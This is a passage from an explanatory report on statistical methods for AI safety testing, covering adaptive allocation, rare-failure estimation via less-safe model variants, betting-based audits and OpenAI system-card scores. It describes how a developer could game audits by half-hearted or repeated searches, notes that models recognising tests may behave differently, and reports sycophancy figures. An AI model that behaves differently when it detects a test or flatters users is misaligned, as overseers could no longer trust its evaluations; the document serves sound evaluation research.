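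The researchers tested this on simulated populations with five slices each, including one whose slices had error rates from 2% to 35%. They compared each method's mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true rate, with that of an oracle that allocates cases using the true standard deviations. With budgets of 100 to 2,000 cases, TS-Neyman's error was at most about 15% above the oracle's, while equal allocation's was 36% to 49% above it. A rule that treated early estimates as exact had between 5 and 79 times the oracle's error.

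They also replayed a real dataset of online comments, using a classifier whose mistakes they already knew, and split the comments into five groups by the classifier's confidence. Of 2,000 labels, the oracle allocated 703 to the least confident group, TS-Neyman allocated 695, and the rule that relied on its early estimates allocated 1,506. Equal allocation had an error only 1% to 21% above the oracle's. An evaluator who can't use a careful adaptive method therefore loses much less by dividing the cases equally than by relying on a tiny pilot.

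TS-Neyman chooses each case after seeing the previous result. This is easy when a program does the grading but harder when clinicians return their assessments in weekly batches. Morikawa and colleagues acknowledge that delays and batches can affect early allocations.

### Predicting the allocation with another model

An evaluator can also try to predict where results will vary before grading anything. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a smaller, cheaper model for this:

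1. The small model answers every question in the pool ten times.
2. An algorithm sorts the questions into five groups according to how much the ten answers differ in meaning. One group contains all the questions on which the answers agree.
3. For each group, the algorithm calculates *p*, the average share of answers that match the most common one. It then allocates cases in proportion to the group's size multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.75.
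4. The evaluator grades the large model's answers to a random sample from each group and calculates the weighted estimate.

Because the formula adds 0.75 to a square root that can't exceed 0.5, no group's sampling rate can be more than about 1.7 times another's, apart from rounding. This limits the damage if the small model is confidently wrong about which questions are hard.

On one benchmark of academic questions, this method's squared error averaged 83.7% of that of a simple random sample, compared with 82.8% for an oracle. Across four benchmarks, it needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. The researchers tested only questions whose answers a program could check. In a safety test, the method would help only if the small model were inconsistent on the requests that the large model mishandles.

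An AI judge's scores can also be used to predict variation, but they can mislead. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, using existing human assessments of whether the evidence supported each answer. They grouped the answers by the judge's score and used the scores to estimate how much the human assessments would vary in each group. Compared with proportional allocation across the same groups, allocation based on these estimates had effects ranging from a 49.5% reduction in squared error to a 71.7% increase.

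In the worst case, the judge assigned a probability close to 1 that the evidence supported each answer in the top-scoring group, but the human assessors agreed only 77% of the time. Because the scores implied very little variation, the rule cut that group's allocation from 25 labels to five. Artificially making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 comparisons across this and other datasets.

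The same mistake would be serious in a safety evaluation, because a judge that confidently passes unsafe responses would steer human graders away from the responses they most need to see. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting more simply, by grouping the responses by score, allocating labels in proportion to each group's size, and combining the human assessments with the usual weights.

They also tested using pilot results to set the allocation. A cautious version reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, compared with an allocation based on scores alone. But when the researchers included the pilot labels in the final estimate, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. An evaluator who reuses pilot results in this way needs to check the margin of error as well as the estimate.

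### When stratifying gains little

Stratifying means dividing the pool into groups and fixing the number of cases drawn from each. This alone often improves the overall estimate very little. A simple random sample of 1,000 of the imaginary assistant's requests would have a standard error of 0.20 points, and fixing the numbers at 940, 50 and 10 would lower it only to 0.19. Most of Neyman allocation's benefit comes from moving cases between slices.

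Grouping test cases helps only if the groups differ in failure rate or in amount of variation. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compares proportional stratified sampling with simple random sampling on several classifiers. It reports relative efficiency, which is the squared error of random sampling divided by that of the other method, so a value above 1 means the other method had lower squared error.

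For a model that reads handwritten digits, grouping images by the predicted digit gave values of 0.95 and 0.99, which is no improvement. For a model that recognises objects in small photographs, grouping by brightness gave 1.01 with 200 labels. But on a company's private dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, grouping records by the prediction and the model version gave 2.57. The predicted digit is evidently a poor guide to whether the model misread the image, while the company's groups tracked its model's errors much better.

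Better allocation doesn't always help much. In the academic benchmark that Liu, Liu and colleagues tested, even the oracle reduced the squared error by only 17%. In the imaginary assistant, Neyman allocation reduces it by 58% compared with a simple random sample, because the slices' failure rates range from 0.1% to 20%. An evaluator whose slices have similar failure rates can sample in proportion to traffic, unless the failure rates of individual slices also matter.

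### Spending the budget on serious failures

Adaptive methods can also search for failures instead of measuring how often they occur. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested such a search on an AI agent that handles airline bookings. The 70 scenarios ranged from looking up a flight to taking payment, and each had an impact score from 1, for a request that only reads information, to 5, for an action the agent can't reverse.

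Their algorithm, a risk-aware form of Thompson sampling, works as follows:

1. It predicts each scenario's chance of failure from features known in advance, such as whether the scenario involves a payment, and combines this with any results for that scenario.
2. It draws a plausible failure probability for each scenario at random, with a wider range for scenarios it has rarely run.
3. It multiplies each draw by the scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product.
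4. It records whether the agent failed, updates its predictions and repeats.

If the algorithm draws a failure probability of 0.3 for a scenario with an impact score of 5, the product is 1.5. For a simple lookup with an impact score of 1 and a drawn probability of 0.9, the product is only 0.9, so the algorithm runs the first scenario.

The researchers replayed 824 recorded trials instead of running new ones. They measured each method by the total impact score of the failures it found, as a percentage of the highest total an oracle could have reached in the same number of trials. With 50 trials, their adaptive method reached 86% and uniform allocation reached 25%. About a third of uniform allocation's trials went to scenarios in which the agent never failed, compared with 2.8% of the adaptive method's.

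Most of this gain doesn't depend on Thompson sampling. A simpler rule, which usually chose the scenario with the highest product of impact score and observed failure rate, reached 82%. The advantage over uniform allocation shrank as the budget grew, and at 700 trials it was 99.7% against 81%. The results come from one set of airline tasks and one agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model.

The method's objective matters more for safety testing because it counts every failure, even one that repeats an earlier one. The algorithm can therefore raise its total by rerunning a scenario that fails reliably. With 50 trials for 70 scenarios, it also left at least 20 untested. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined at that budget, not verified as safe.

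### Minimum quotas

Allocating tests to measure the overall rate can neglect a small slice, and so can searching for failures. Morikawa and colleagues warn that an allocation designed to measure an average may give few cases to groups with little weight or little variation, even when those groups matter for safety or fairness. They recommend setting a minimum number of cases for each slice, deciding in advance which slices to report, and publishing the case count and uncertainty for each.

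Slice C receives a reasonable number of cases under Neyman allocation because it carries 1% of traffic. If it carried 0.1%, with the difference going to slice A, it would receive only 11 of the 1,000 cases. Its estimated failure rate would then have a standard error of 12 percentage points, even though the people in it would be in just as much danger. A quota of 150 cases for the slice would reduce that to 3.3 points, while raising the standard error of the overall rate only from 0.12 to 0.13 points.

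An evaluator can set a quota for each slice without knowing its failure rate. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result can't exceed 0.5, so 100 random cases from a slice give a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Fifty slices would then need 5,000 cases, so the evaluator has to decide which slices are important enough to measure separately.

A fixed minimum doesn't protect the overall estimate if the evaluator takes too few cases from a large slice with rare failures. A sample of 100 cases from slice A would contain no failures about nine times in ten. As a second safeguard, the evaluator can give every slice at least half the cases it would receive in a proportional test. Each term in the variance formula is then at most twice its value in a proportional test. For the imaginary assistant, the standard error of the overall rate would be at most 0.27 points, however badly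 the evaluator allocated the other half of the budget.

### Failures too rare to observe even within a slice

Oversampling a slice helps only if failures in it are common enough to observe. If a model fails on one in 10,000 requests in its worst slice, an evaluator who drew all 1,000 test cases from that slice would still see no failures about 90% of the time.

Evaluators can get a more precise estimate from the same budget by sampling some cases within each slice more often than others. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro used importance sampling, in which they sampled cases more often when the model's own scores suggested an error, then gave each of those cases less weight in the estimate. Combined with stratifying, this was about nine times as efficient as random sampling for the handwritten digits, where stratifying alone had gained nothing. The gain depends on the quality of the scores. In a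 breast cancer dataset, importance sampling without stratifying did slightly worse than random sampling.

Language models are also difficult to test because the same prompt can produce different responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when they took one response to each, always using the model's most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A model that passes a test case once may therefore fail it occasionally, and a popular assistant may receive similar requests many thousands of times.

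Angell and colleagues estimate how often this happens without sampling thousands of responses to every request. They deliberately make a less safe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity while it writes, and collect responses from that version. They then weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it. Let *P*(*x*) be the original model's probability of producing response *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the less safe version's probability. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if a judge finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise. With *k* responses from the less safe version, the estimated probability of harm is

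(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) *P*(*xᵢ*) / *Q*(*xᵢ*)

If the less safe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

The adjustment must be strong enough to produce failures but weak enough that the responses still resemble what the original would write. The researchers therefore blend the two versions, or switch back to the original partway through a response, and choose the settings using a subset of the requests. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

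Unlike oversampling a slice, which changes the mix of requests, this method keeps the request the same and changes the model. The ratio *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) is easier to calculate accurately than a slice's weight because it comes from the two models' own probabilities rather than from data about real use. But it corrects only for the change in the model, so to estimate the failure rate in real use, the evaluator still needs to know how often people send each request.

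The probability of a harmful response to one request is also a poor guide to the probability for similar requests. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million, but it was 19% after an ordinary rewording. Measuring a slice therefore still requires many different requests from it, even if measuring each one takes little compute.

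The method has other limits. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can use it on open-weight models but usually not on commercial ones. The estimate leaves out any harmful responses that the judge misses. If the original model has a kind of failure that the less safe version rarely produces, most estimates will also be too low.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also start with a less safe variant of the model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blend the variant with the original in different proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. They find that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original. If compliance drops from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over equal steps, the line predicts 0.01% at the next step. The evaluator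 can therefore measure the blends that fail often and extend the line to the original model, which may fail too rarely to measure directly.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, using requests that the model had refused in all of 100 attempts. The method had to separate requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. It matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it outperformed importance sampling. Separating the two groups is easier than estimating each rate accurately, so the result is stronger evidence that the method can find risky requests than that it can measure their risk. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and they note that it may not hold in other settings. An evaluator who used it to predict a one-in-a-million failure rate would have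 little chance of checking the prediction directly.

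## Testing whether any weak slice exists

An evaluator looking for a weak slice rarely plans every case in advance. If a few questions about medicines go badly, the evaluator will probably ask more of them, and may stop once the problem seems clear. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) say practitioners often work this way with only 10 to 50 cases, because grading is slow and expensive. Their paper, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, presents a method for drawing valid conclusions from such a search. The method tests whether any weak slice exists, but doesn't measure how often the model fails.

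### Why ordinary statistics fail here

When testers write each prompt in reaction to the previous result, nobody knows what chance a prompt had of being selected. The results therefore can't be used to estimate an average, even with weighting.

Ordinary significance tests also fail if the evaluator checks the results after every case, because a test at the 5% level assumes that the number of cases was fixed beforehand. Suppose a slice's true pass rate is exactly 90%, which meets the required standard, and the evaluator stops as soon as the observed rate is significantly below 90%. Within 20 cases, the chance of wrongly calling the slice weak is about 9%, and trying more slices raises the risk further.

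Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* that a false alarm is typically certain when there is no limit on the number of cases. They argue for methods that let evaluators look at results early, since nobody can enforce a ban on it.

### Two competing hypotheses

Before the audit, Zhou and colleagues set a minimum traffic share, ε, and a minimum pass rate, *q*. A failure mode is a slice *S* that has at least that share of traffic and a pass rate, *V*(*S*), below *q*. The "model's null" is the hypothesis that there are no failure modes:

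*V*(*S*) ≥ *q* for every slice *S* with a traffic share of at least ε

An evaluator who rejects this hypothesis has evidence that a weak slice exists. Unlike Domino's definition of underperformance, this standard is absolute.

The result depends heavily on ε. The researchers used 5%, which would exclude the imaginary assistant's slice C because it makes up only 1% of traffic. Even if all the assistant's failures fell within a single 5% slice, that slice would fail only 7.9% of the time. The assistant would therefore have no failure modes at a 90% standard, despite failing one in five people in slice C. To cover slice C, an evaluator has to set ε at 1% or lower.

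Failing to reject the model's null doesn't show that the model is sound, because the evaluator may have searched badly. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second hypothesis, the "auditor's null", which is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode. A strategy is any way of choosing the next slice from the results so far, and the auditor doesn't have to write it down. Let *S*ₜ be the slice chosen at step *t*, and let *m* be a search budget set in advance. The hypothesis is that the auditor settles on weak slices by step *m* at the latest:

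there is a step τ ≤ *m* such that *V*(*S*ₜ) < *q* for every *t* ≥ τ

If the auditor rejects this hypothesis, the model passes the audit.

The two hypotheses can't both be true, because an auditor can't select a weak slice unless one exists. Both are false if a weak slice exists but the auditor's strategy misses it.

### Testing by betting

The evaluator tests the model's null hypothesis by placing an imaginary bet against it on every case. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a 2026 review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings from betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the hypothesis. An e-process is a running total of these winnings, updated after each case.

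Suppose the standard is a 90% pass rate and the evaluator suspects that some slice passes only 70% of the time. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1. After each case, the evaluator divides the probability of the result at a 70% pass rate by its probability at a 90% pass rate, then multiplies the stake by that ratio. The ratio is 0.3/0.1, or 3, for a failure and 0.7/0.9, or 7/9, for a pass.

| Case | Result | Multiplier | Evidence so far |
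|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 7/9 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Fail | 3 | 2.33 |
| 3 | Pass | 7/9 | 1.81 |
| 4 | Fail | 3 | 5.44 |
| 5 | Pass | 7/9 | 4.23 |
| 6 | Pass | 7/9 | 3.29 |
| 7 | Fail | 3 | 9.88 |
| 8 | Pass | 7/9 | 7.68 |
| 9 | Fail | 3 | 23.05 |

After nine cases, four of them failures, the evidence is about 23. The evaluator rejects the hypothesis when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20, so the evaluator can stop and conclude that a weak slice exists.

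The rule works because the bets can't profit on average if the model's null is true. On a slice the model passes exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is (0.9 × 7/9) + (0.1 × 3) = 1, and on a better slice it is below 1. A bettor who starts with 1 therefore has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, the bettor could profit on average by stopping at 20.

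This reasoning holds whichever slice the evaluator picks next, so the evaluator can switch slices on a hunch or stop at any time. If every slice above the minimum size meets the standard, the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. Evidence also accumulates across slices. However, the evaluator has to set each bet before seeing the result and draw each case at random from the chosen slice. Someone who handpicks the hardest prompts in a slice may be testing a much smaller slice that falls below the minimum size.

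Stopping early can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. Ramdas and Wang give the example of distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. An ordinary test needs 280 tosses. A closely related sequential test, which multiplies the evidence together in the same way, needed fewer than 140 on average in their simulations.

How quickly the evidence grows depends on the bet. If a slice passes 70% of the time, the bets in the example need about 20 cases on average to reach the limit. A slice that passes 85% of the time is also below the standard, but the evidence from the same bets would tend to shrink. For that slice, an evaluator who bet on 85% instead would need about 245 cases on average.

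Zhou and colleagues improve on fixed bets in two ways. First, they estimate the pass rate from earlier results and bet on that estimate. Second, they divide the initial stake among imaginary bettors who start at different points, so that part of it is still untouched if the search takes a while to find a weak slice. Without this division, if the first 20 cases all pass, the evidence in the example falls to 0.007, and the evaluator has to win back that loss after finding a weak slice.

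Rejecting the model's null hypothesis shows that a weak slice exists, but doesn't identify the slice or measure its failure rate. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to report specific behaviours while limiting the expected share of those reports that are false discoveries. An evaluator who needs to tell a developer what to fix would also want results like these.

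### Testing whether the model has passed

A test of the auditor's null can't be useful before step *m*, because until then an auditor who is about to find a weak slice could have chosen exactly the same slices as one who never will. Zhou and colleagues prove that any valid test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of passing a model before that step, even if the model deserves to pass.

From step *m*, the auditor places a second series of bets that the pass rate is above the standard. If the standard is 90% and the auditor bets on a pass rate of 95%, each pass multiplies the evidence by 1.06 and each failure halves it. The model would need 56 passes in a row to reach the limit of 20. In the earlier example, only three failures in a row are needed to reject the model's null, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

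The full procedure is as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a slice, using any results so far, and draws a random case from it.
2. Someone grades the response, and the auditor updates the evidence against the model's null.
3. If that evidence reaches 1/α, the audit ends because the auditor has detected a failure mode.
4. From step *m* onwards, the auditor also updates the evidence against the auditor's null. If that evidence reaches 1/α, the audit ends and the model passes.
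5. Otherwise, the auditor returns to step 1. If the cases run out first, the audit is inconclusive.

At most one of the two hypotheses is true, so running both tests doesn't double the risk of wrongly rejecting a true one. With a limit of 20 for each test, that risk is at most 5%.

### How the method performed

The researchers first tried the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. They set the standard at 85% accuracy and made the simulated model weak at chemistry. Its chemistry accuracy ranged from 25% to 40% in the most severe version and from 60% to 77% in the mildest. Another version had no weak slice. They ran 100 simulations of each version. Each audit could use up to 250 cases, with a search budget of 40.

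Their adaptive auditor was a program that retrained a small predictive model after every case. If this model predicted that the worst 5% of questions fell below the standard, the program sampled from those. Otherwise it sampled questions where performance might be weak. The researchers compared it with two strategies fixed in advance. One sampled evenly across known subjects and education levels, and the other used 30 extra questions to choose where to sample. They also included an "oracle" that was given the weak slice at the start.

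The adaptive auditor detected the weakness much more often than the two fixed strategies, and it did best with both improvements to the betting. The fixed strategies often passed models that had a weak slice. Those passes were mathematically correct, because the strategies hadn't settled on a weak slice, but they didn't prove that the models were sound.

Zhou and colleagues report that their method can reach a conclusion with as few as 20 cases. In this experiment, only the oracle was that fast, needing 15 to 25. Twenty cases is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many an evaluator needs to confirm a strong suspicion, but not of how many it takes to find an unknown weakness.

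The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 answers to compare. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but only 58% on whether a patient was high priority and 79% on mental health needs. The researchers set the standard at 83%, and 11 of the 28 categories fell below it.

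The researchers ran 40 simulated audits of up to 400 answers, starting with 20 random ones. The auditor had the text of each note and a definition of the category, but not the categories' accuracy. It still learned to sample weak categories more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. The version with both improvements again detected the problem most often and with the fewest cases, except for an auditor that the researchers had told about a weak category.

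Both experiments were fairly easy tests of the search, because chemistry made up 42% of the science questions and more than a third of the clinical categories were weak. The results show that an adaptive search can find large weaknesses efficiently, but they don't show how it would perform on a slice as small as C.

The researchers also tested auditors that chose from questions written by a language model, as an evaluator might when no real data exist. They point out that a weakness found this way may occupy less than the minimum share of real traffic. Likewise, a failure to find any weakness in the generated questions may not hold for the questions people ask.

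### What a passed audit certifies

Finding a weak slice refutes the claim that the model is sound, subject to the test's 5% risk of error. Passing an audit shows only that this search didn't find a weak slice. A pass supports the claim that none exists only if the search would eventually have found one if there were one.

Zhou and colleagues call a strategy asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the slices it chooses eventually have pass rates below the standard. They prove that, under this condition, the model's null and the auditor's null become exact opposites as the search budget grows. Random sampling can satisfy the condition if the auditor uses the results to train a predictor that becomes accurate with enough data. But the condition doesn't limit how many cases the search takes, so a strategy that would find slice C after 50,000 cases may well miss it in 250.

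For a search of limited length, a more useful question is how likely the search was to find a real weakness. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the probability of finding nothing if the model is unsafe with the probability of finding nothing if it is safe. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% estimate that a weak slice exists and uses a search with a 5% false-alarm rate. Finding nothing lowers that estimate to about 10% if the search finds 90% of real weak slices, but only to about 46% if it finds 20% of them.

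Running more cases within one search doesn't solve this problem. Kaur argues that an adaptive search counts as a single trial, however many prompts it uses, because each prompt depends on earlier results. An evaluator can estimate the search's success rate by running it on a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them.

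Another kind of certificate depends less on how good the search is. The method of Li, Hays and colleagues puts an upper limit on the probability that the next session will reveal a new type of failure. It too uses betting and lets a developer stop at any time. The sessions have to come from real use, unless the evaluator knows the sampling probabilities and can correct for any oversampling.

This certificate can require a lot of data. In the experiment with coding agents, certifying that the probability was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions, even with a correct label for every session. Using an automated judge with spot checks reduced the number of correct labels needed to 896, but increased the number of sessions to 8,943. The limit also covers only unseen types of failure and treats them all as equally serious. Once a tester has seen the imaginary assistant mishandle a conversation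 in slice C, further failures of the same type no longer count towards the limit, even if the assistant still fails one in five people there.

### When the searcher would rather find nothing

The guarantee against false alarms holds for any search strategy, including a hostile one. If a competitor finds a weak slice using properly drawn and graded cases, the developer can't dismiss the result by pointing to the competitor's motives. But a half-hearted search can miss a weak slice, so a pass from someone who would rather find nothing is much weaker evidence.

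Ramdas and Wang describe a related problem in drug regulation. Suppose a company knows that its drug doesn't work, but a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and useless drugs have a 5% chance of approval. The company can expect to gain $40 million by running the trial. Ramdas and Wang suggest tying the reward to the strength of the evidence, so that a company with a useless drug can't expect to make money. This works because a drug company needs evidence to win approval, whereas a developer whose model counts as sound until someone finds a weak slice benefits when the search produces no evidence.

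A developer could get a pass without faking any results. Suppose it draws one case in ten from a slice with a 70% pass rate and the rest from slices that never fail. With the bets described above, the model would pass after roughly 95 cases beyond the search budget, despite failing about three of them. Rejecting the auditor's null shows only that at least one slice chosen from step *m* onwards met the standard, and in this search most of them did.

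The developer could also repeat the search and report only the best result. If each search independently has a 60% chance of finding the weak slice, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five searches will miss it. Ramdas and Wang warn that evidence from successive experiments can be combined only if nobody discards or hides an unfavourable result.

The written instructions for a search can affect what it finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same attacking model and method. They found that success rates varied with features of the instructions, such as their length and how precisely they named the risk. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has some control over the result.

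A certificate that the search was thorough may not help either. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes how a firm could show a court that it has searched reasonably hard for a fairer algorithm, by putting an upper limit on what it would gain by continuing. But that limit doesn't apply to a different kind of search. For example, a developer that never tested the language in slice C could truthfully say that more English prompts were unlikely to reveal anything new.

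A positive control would be harder to get around, provided someone other than the developer chose the weakness. An outside evaluator could prepare 20 models, each with a different hidden weak slice, and ask the developer to run its usual search on all of them. A later pass on the developer's own model would be informative if the search had found 18 of the slices, but nearly worthless if it had found only four. The developer might still search harder on the prepared models than on its own, so the evaluator would need to mix them all together without revealing which was the developer's.

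## Reading scores from tests built on known failures

Most people who judge a safety evaluation didn't run it and rely on the scores in a system card, the developer's report on how it tested a new model and what it found. OpenAI's system cards are a useful example because several report scores on both a challenging test set and an approximately representative one, sometimes for the same model and the same kind of failure.

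### From saturated tests to Production Benchmarks

By mid-2025, OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content, such as hateful material or advice on committing crimes, was no longer informative. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives scores in eight categories, each showing the share of responses that didn't break the company's policies. ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use other tools, scored 1.000 in six categories, and its lowest score was 0.988. OpenAI called the test relatively saturated and introduced a harder one, Production Benchmarks, made up of multi-turn conversations in several languages. The same model scored between 0.803 and 0.989 on the harder test.

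The new test, Production Benchmarks, could separate models again. ChatGPT agent matched OpenAI's earlier model o3 on the standard test but beat it in all 11 categories of the new one, by as much as 14.5 percentage points. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results from both tests a month later and repeated a plan to stop publishing results from the older one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports disallowed-content results only from Production Benchmarks and other newer tests.

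OpenAI's description of the test changed too. In the 2025 cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI described the test's conversations as "representative of production data", meaning real use. A reader could have concluded that ChatGPT agent failed in about a fifth of real conversations involving threats or harassment. By the release of GPT-5.2 that December, OpenAI was calling them challenging examples from production data. It said it had built the test around cases its existing models didn't yet handle ideally, and warned that the error rates didn't represent average traffic. The cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra repeat that warning.

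Parts of the harder test have since become saturated as well. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 1.000 for extremism. A test built on old models' failures becomes less useful as new models stop failing in the same ways, so the developer has to keep adding cases, and each addition makes scores harder to compare over time.

### Two harassment figures for one model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two measurements of harassment that differ by a factor of about 320. GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on Production Benchmarks, which means that 17.8% of its responses broke the policy. On conversations resembling ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would contain a response marked as potentially breaking it.

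Both figures can be right because they have different denominators. The 17.8% is a share of conversations that OpenAI chose because they were difficult. The 0.056% is a share of all conversation turns, most of which are about recipes, homework, code and other subjects that rarely prompt harassing output.

The estimate can't replace the challenging score, because an average can be low even when a model often fails on one slice. For example, GPT-5.5 could fail 17.8% of the time in conversations like those in the challenging set and never fail elsewhere. If such conversations made up about one turn in 320, its overall failure rate would be only 0.056%.

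The challenging score can't replace the estimate either. If difficult conversations made up one turn in 100, a 17.8% failure rate on them would mean 178 failures per 100,000 turns. If they made up one in 10,000, it would mean about two. To combine the two kinds of result, an evaluator needs to know the difficult cases' share of traffic, which the weighting formula also requires.

Williams and colleagues report both kinds of figure for GPT-5.4 in nine categories. The rates in use come from real conversations after its release.

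| Category | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
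| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor converts failure rates on challenging prompts into failure rates in use. Graphic violence has the second-highest failure rate on challenging prompts but only the fifth-highest in use. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing but failed in both categories in use. A perfect score on a challenging set can mean that the set no longer contains the cases the model gets wrong.

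OpenAI uses a fixed conversion for a test of gender bias. The GPT-5.4 card describes more than 600 prompts, chosen because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased responses to them. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the measured bias by ten. That may be a fair approximation for GPT-4o-mini, but a newer model could have improved much more, or much less, on these prompts than on others.

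A test built from selected cases can still track changes in real use. OpenAI measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on a fixed set of messages that could provoke it. The score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, a drop of 64%. In OpenAI's early tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. This was a large change in one behaviour, so it's modest evidence that challenging test sets can predict smaller changes.

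### Estimating failure rates before release

OpenAI's representative estimates come from deployment simulation. A developer can't observe a model's failures in use before releasing it, but it does have conversations with the previous model. Williams and colleagues use them as follows:

1. They draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, remove identifying information, and keep each conversation only up to the sampled message.
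2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions labels the responses in each category. The share it marks as failures is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real responses, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

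The conversations are sampled in roughly their natural proportions, so nobody has to define slices or estimate their weights. But the sample isn't fully representative, because it leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. A slice made up mainly of questions about uploaded medical records would hardly appear in it.

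Real conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When the researchers had a model judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real use.

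The researchers compared 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories and three models, with the rates they later measured. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are more than 100 times as common as others, so anyone who knew roughly which failures were common and which were rare would also get a high correlation.

Predicting the direction of change is a harder test. In the nine categories that Production Benchmarks also cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts couldn't predict a change. In other cases, they predicted the wrong direction. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing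 rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses in use.

Forecasting the size of a rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average. Many rates had barely changed, which made that assumption hard to beat. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and simulation was closer in eight of those. Simulation is therefore more useful for detecting a large change than for measuring a small one.

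Williams and colleagues also tried to predict failure rates in use from challenging scores. For each category, they used data from three earlier models to fit a line relating the logarithm of the failure rate on the challenging tests to the logarithm of the rate in use. Simulation was more accurate than this method in six of nine categories. For non-violent wrongdoing, the fitted line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses and simulation predicted 12.0, while the measured rate was 11.4. For harassment, the line's prediction of 47.6 was closer to the measured rate of 63.4 than simulation's 36.5.

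The researchers publicly registered their forecasts, revised them after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results, and corrected two errors after looking. They therefore don't treat the advantage over challenging prompts as confirmed, although it was statistically significant.

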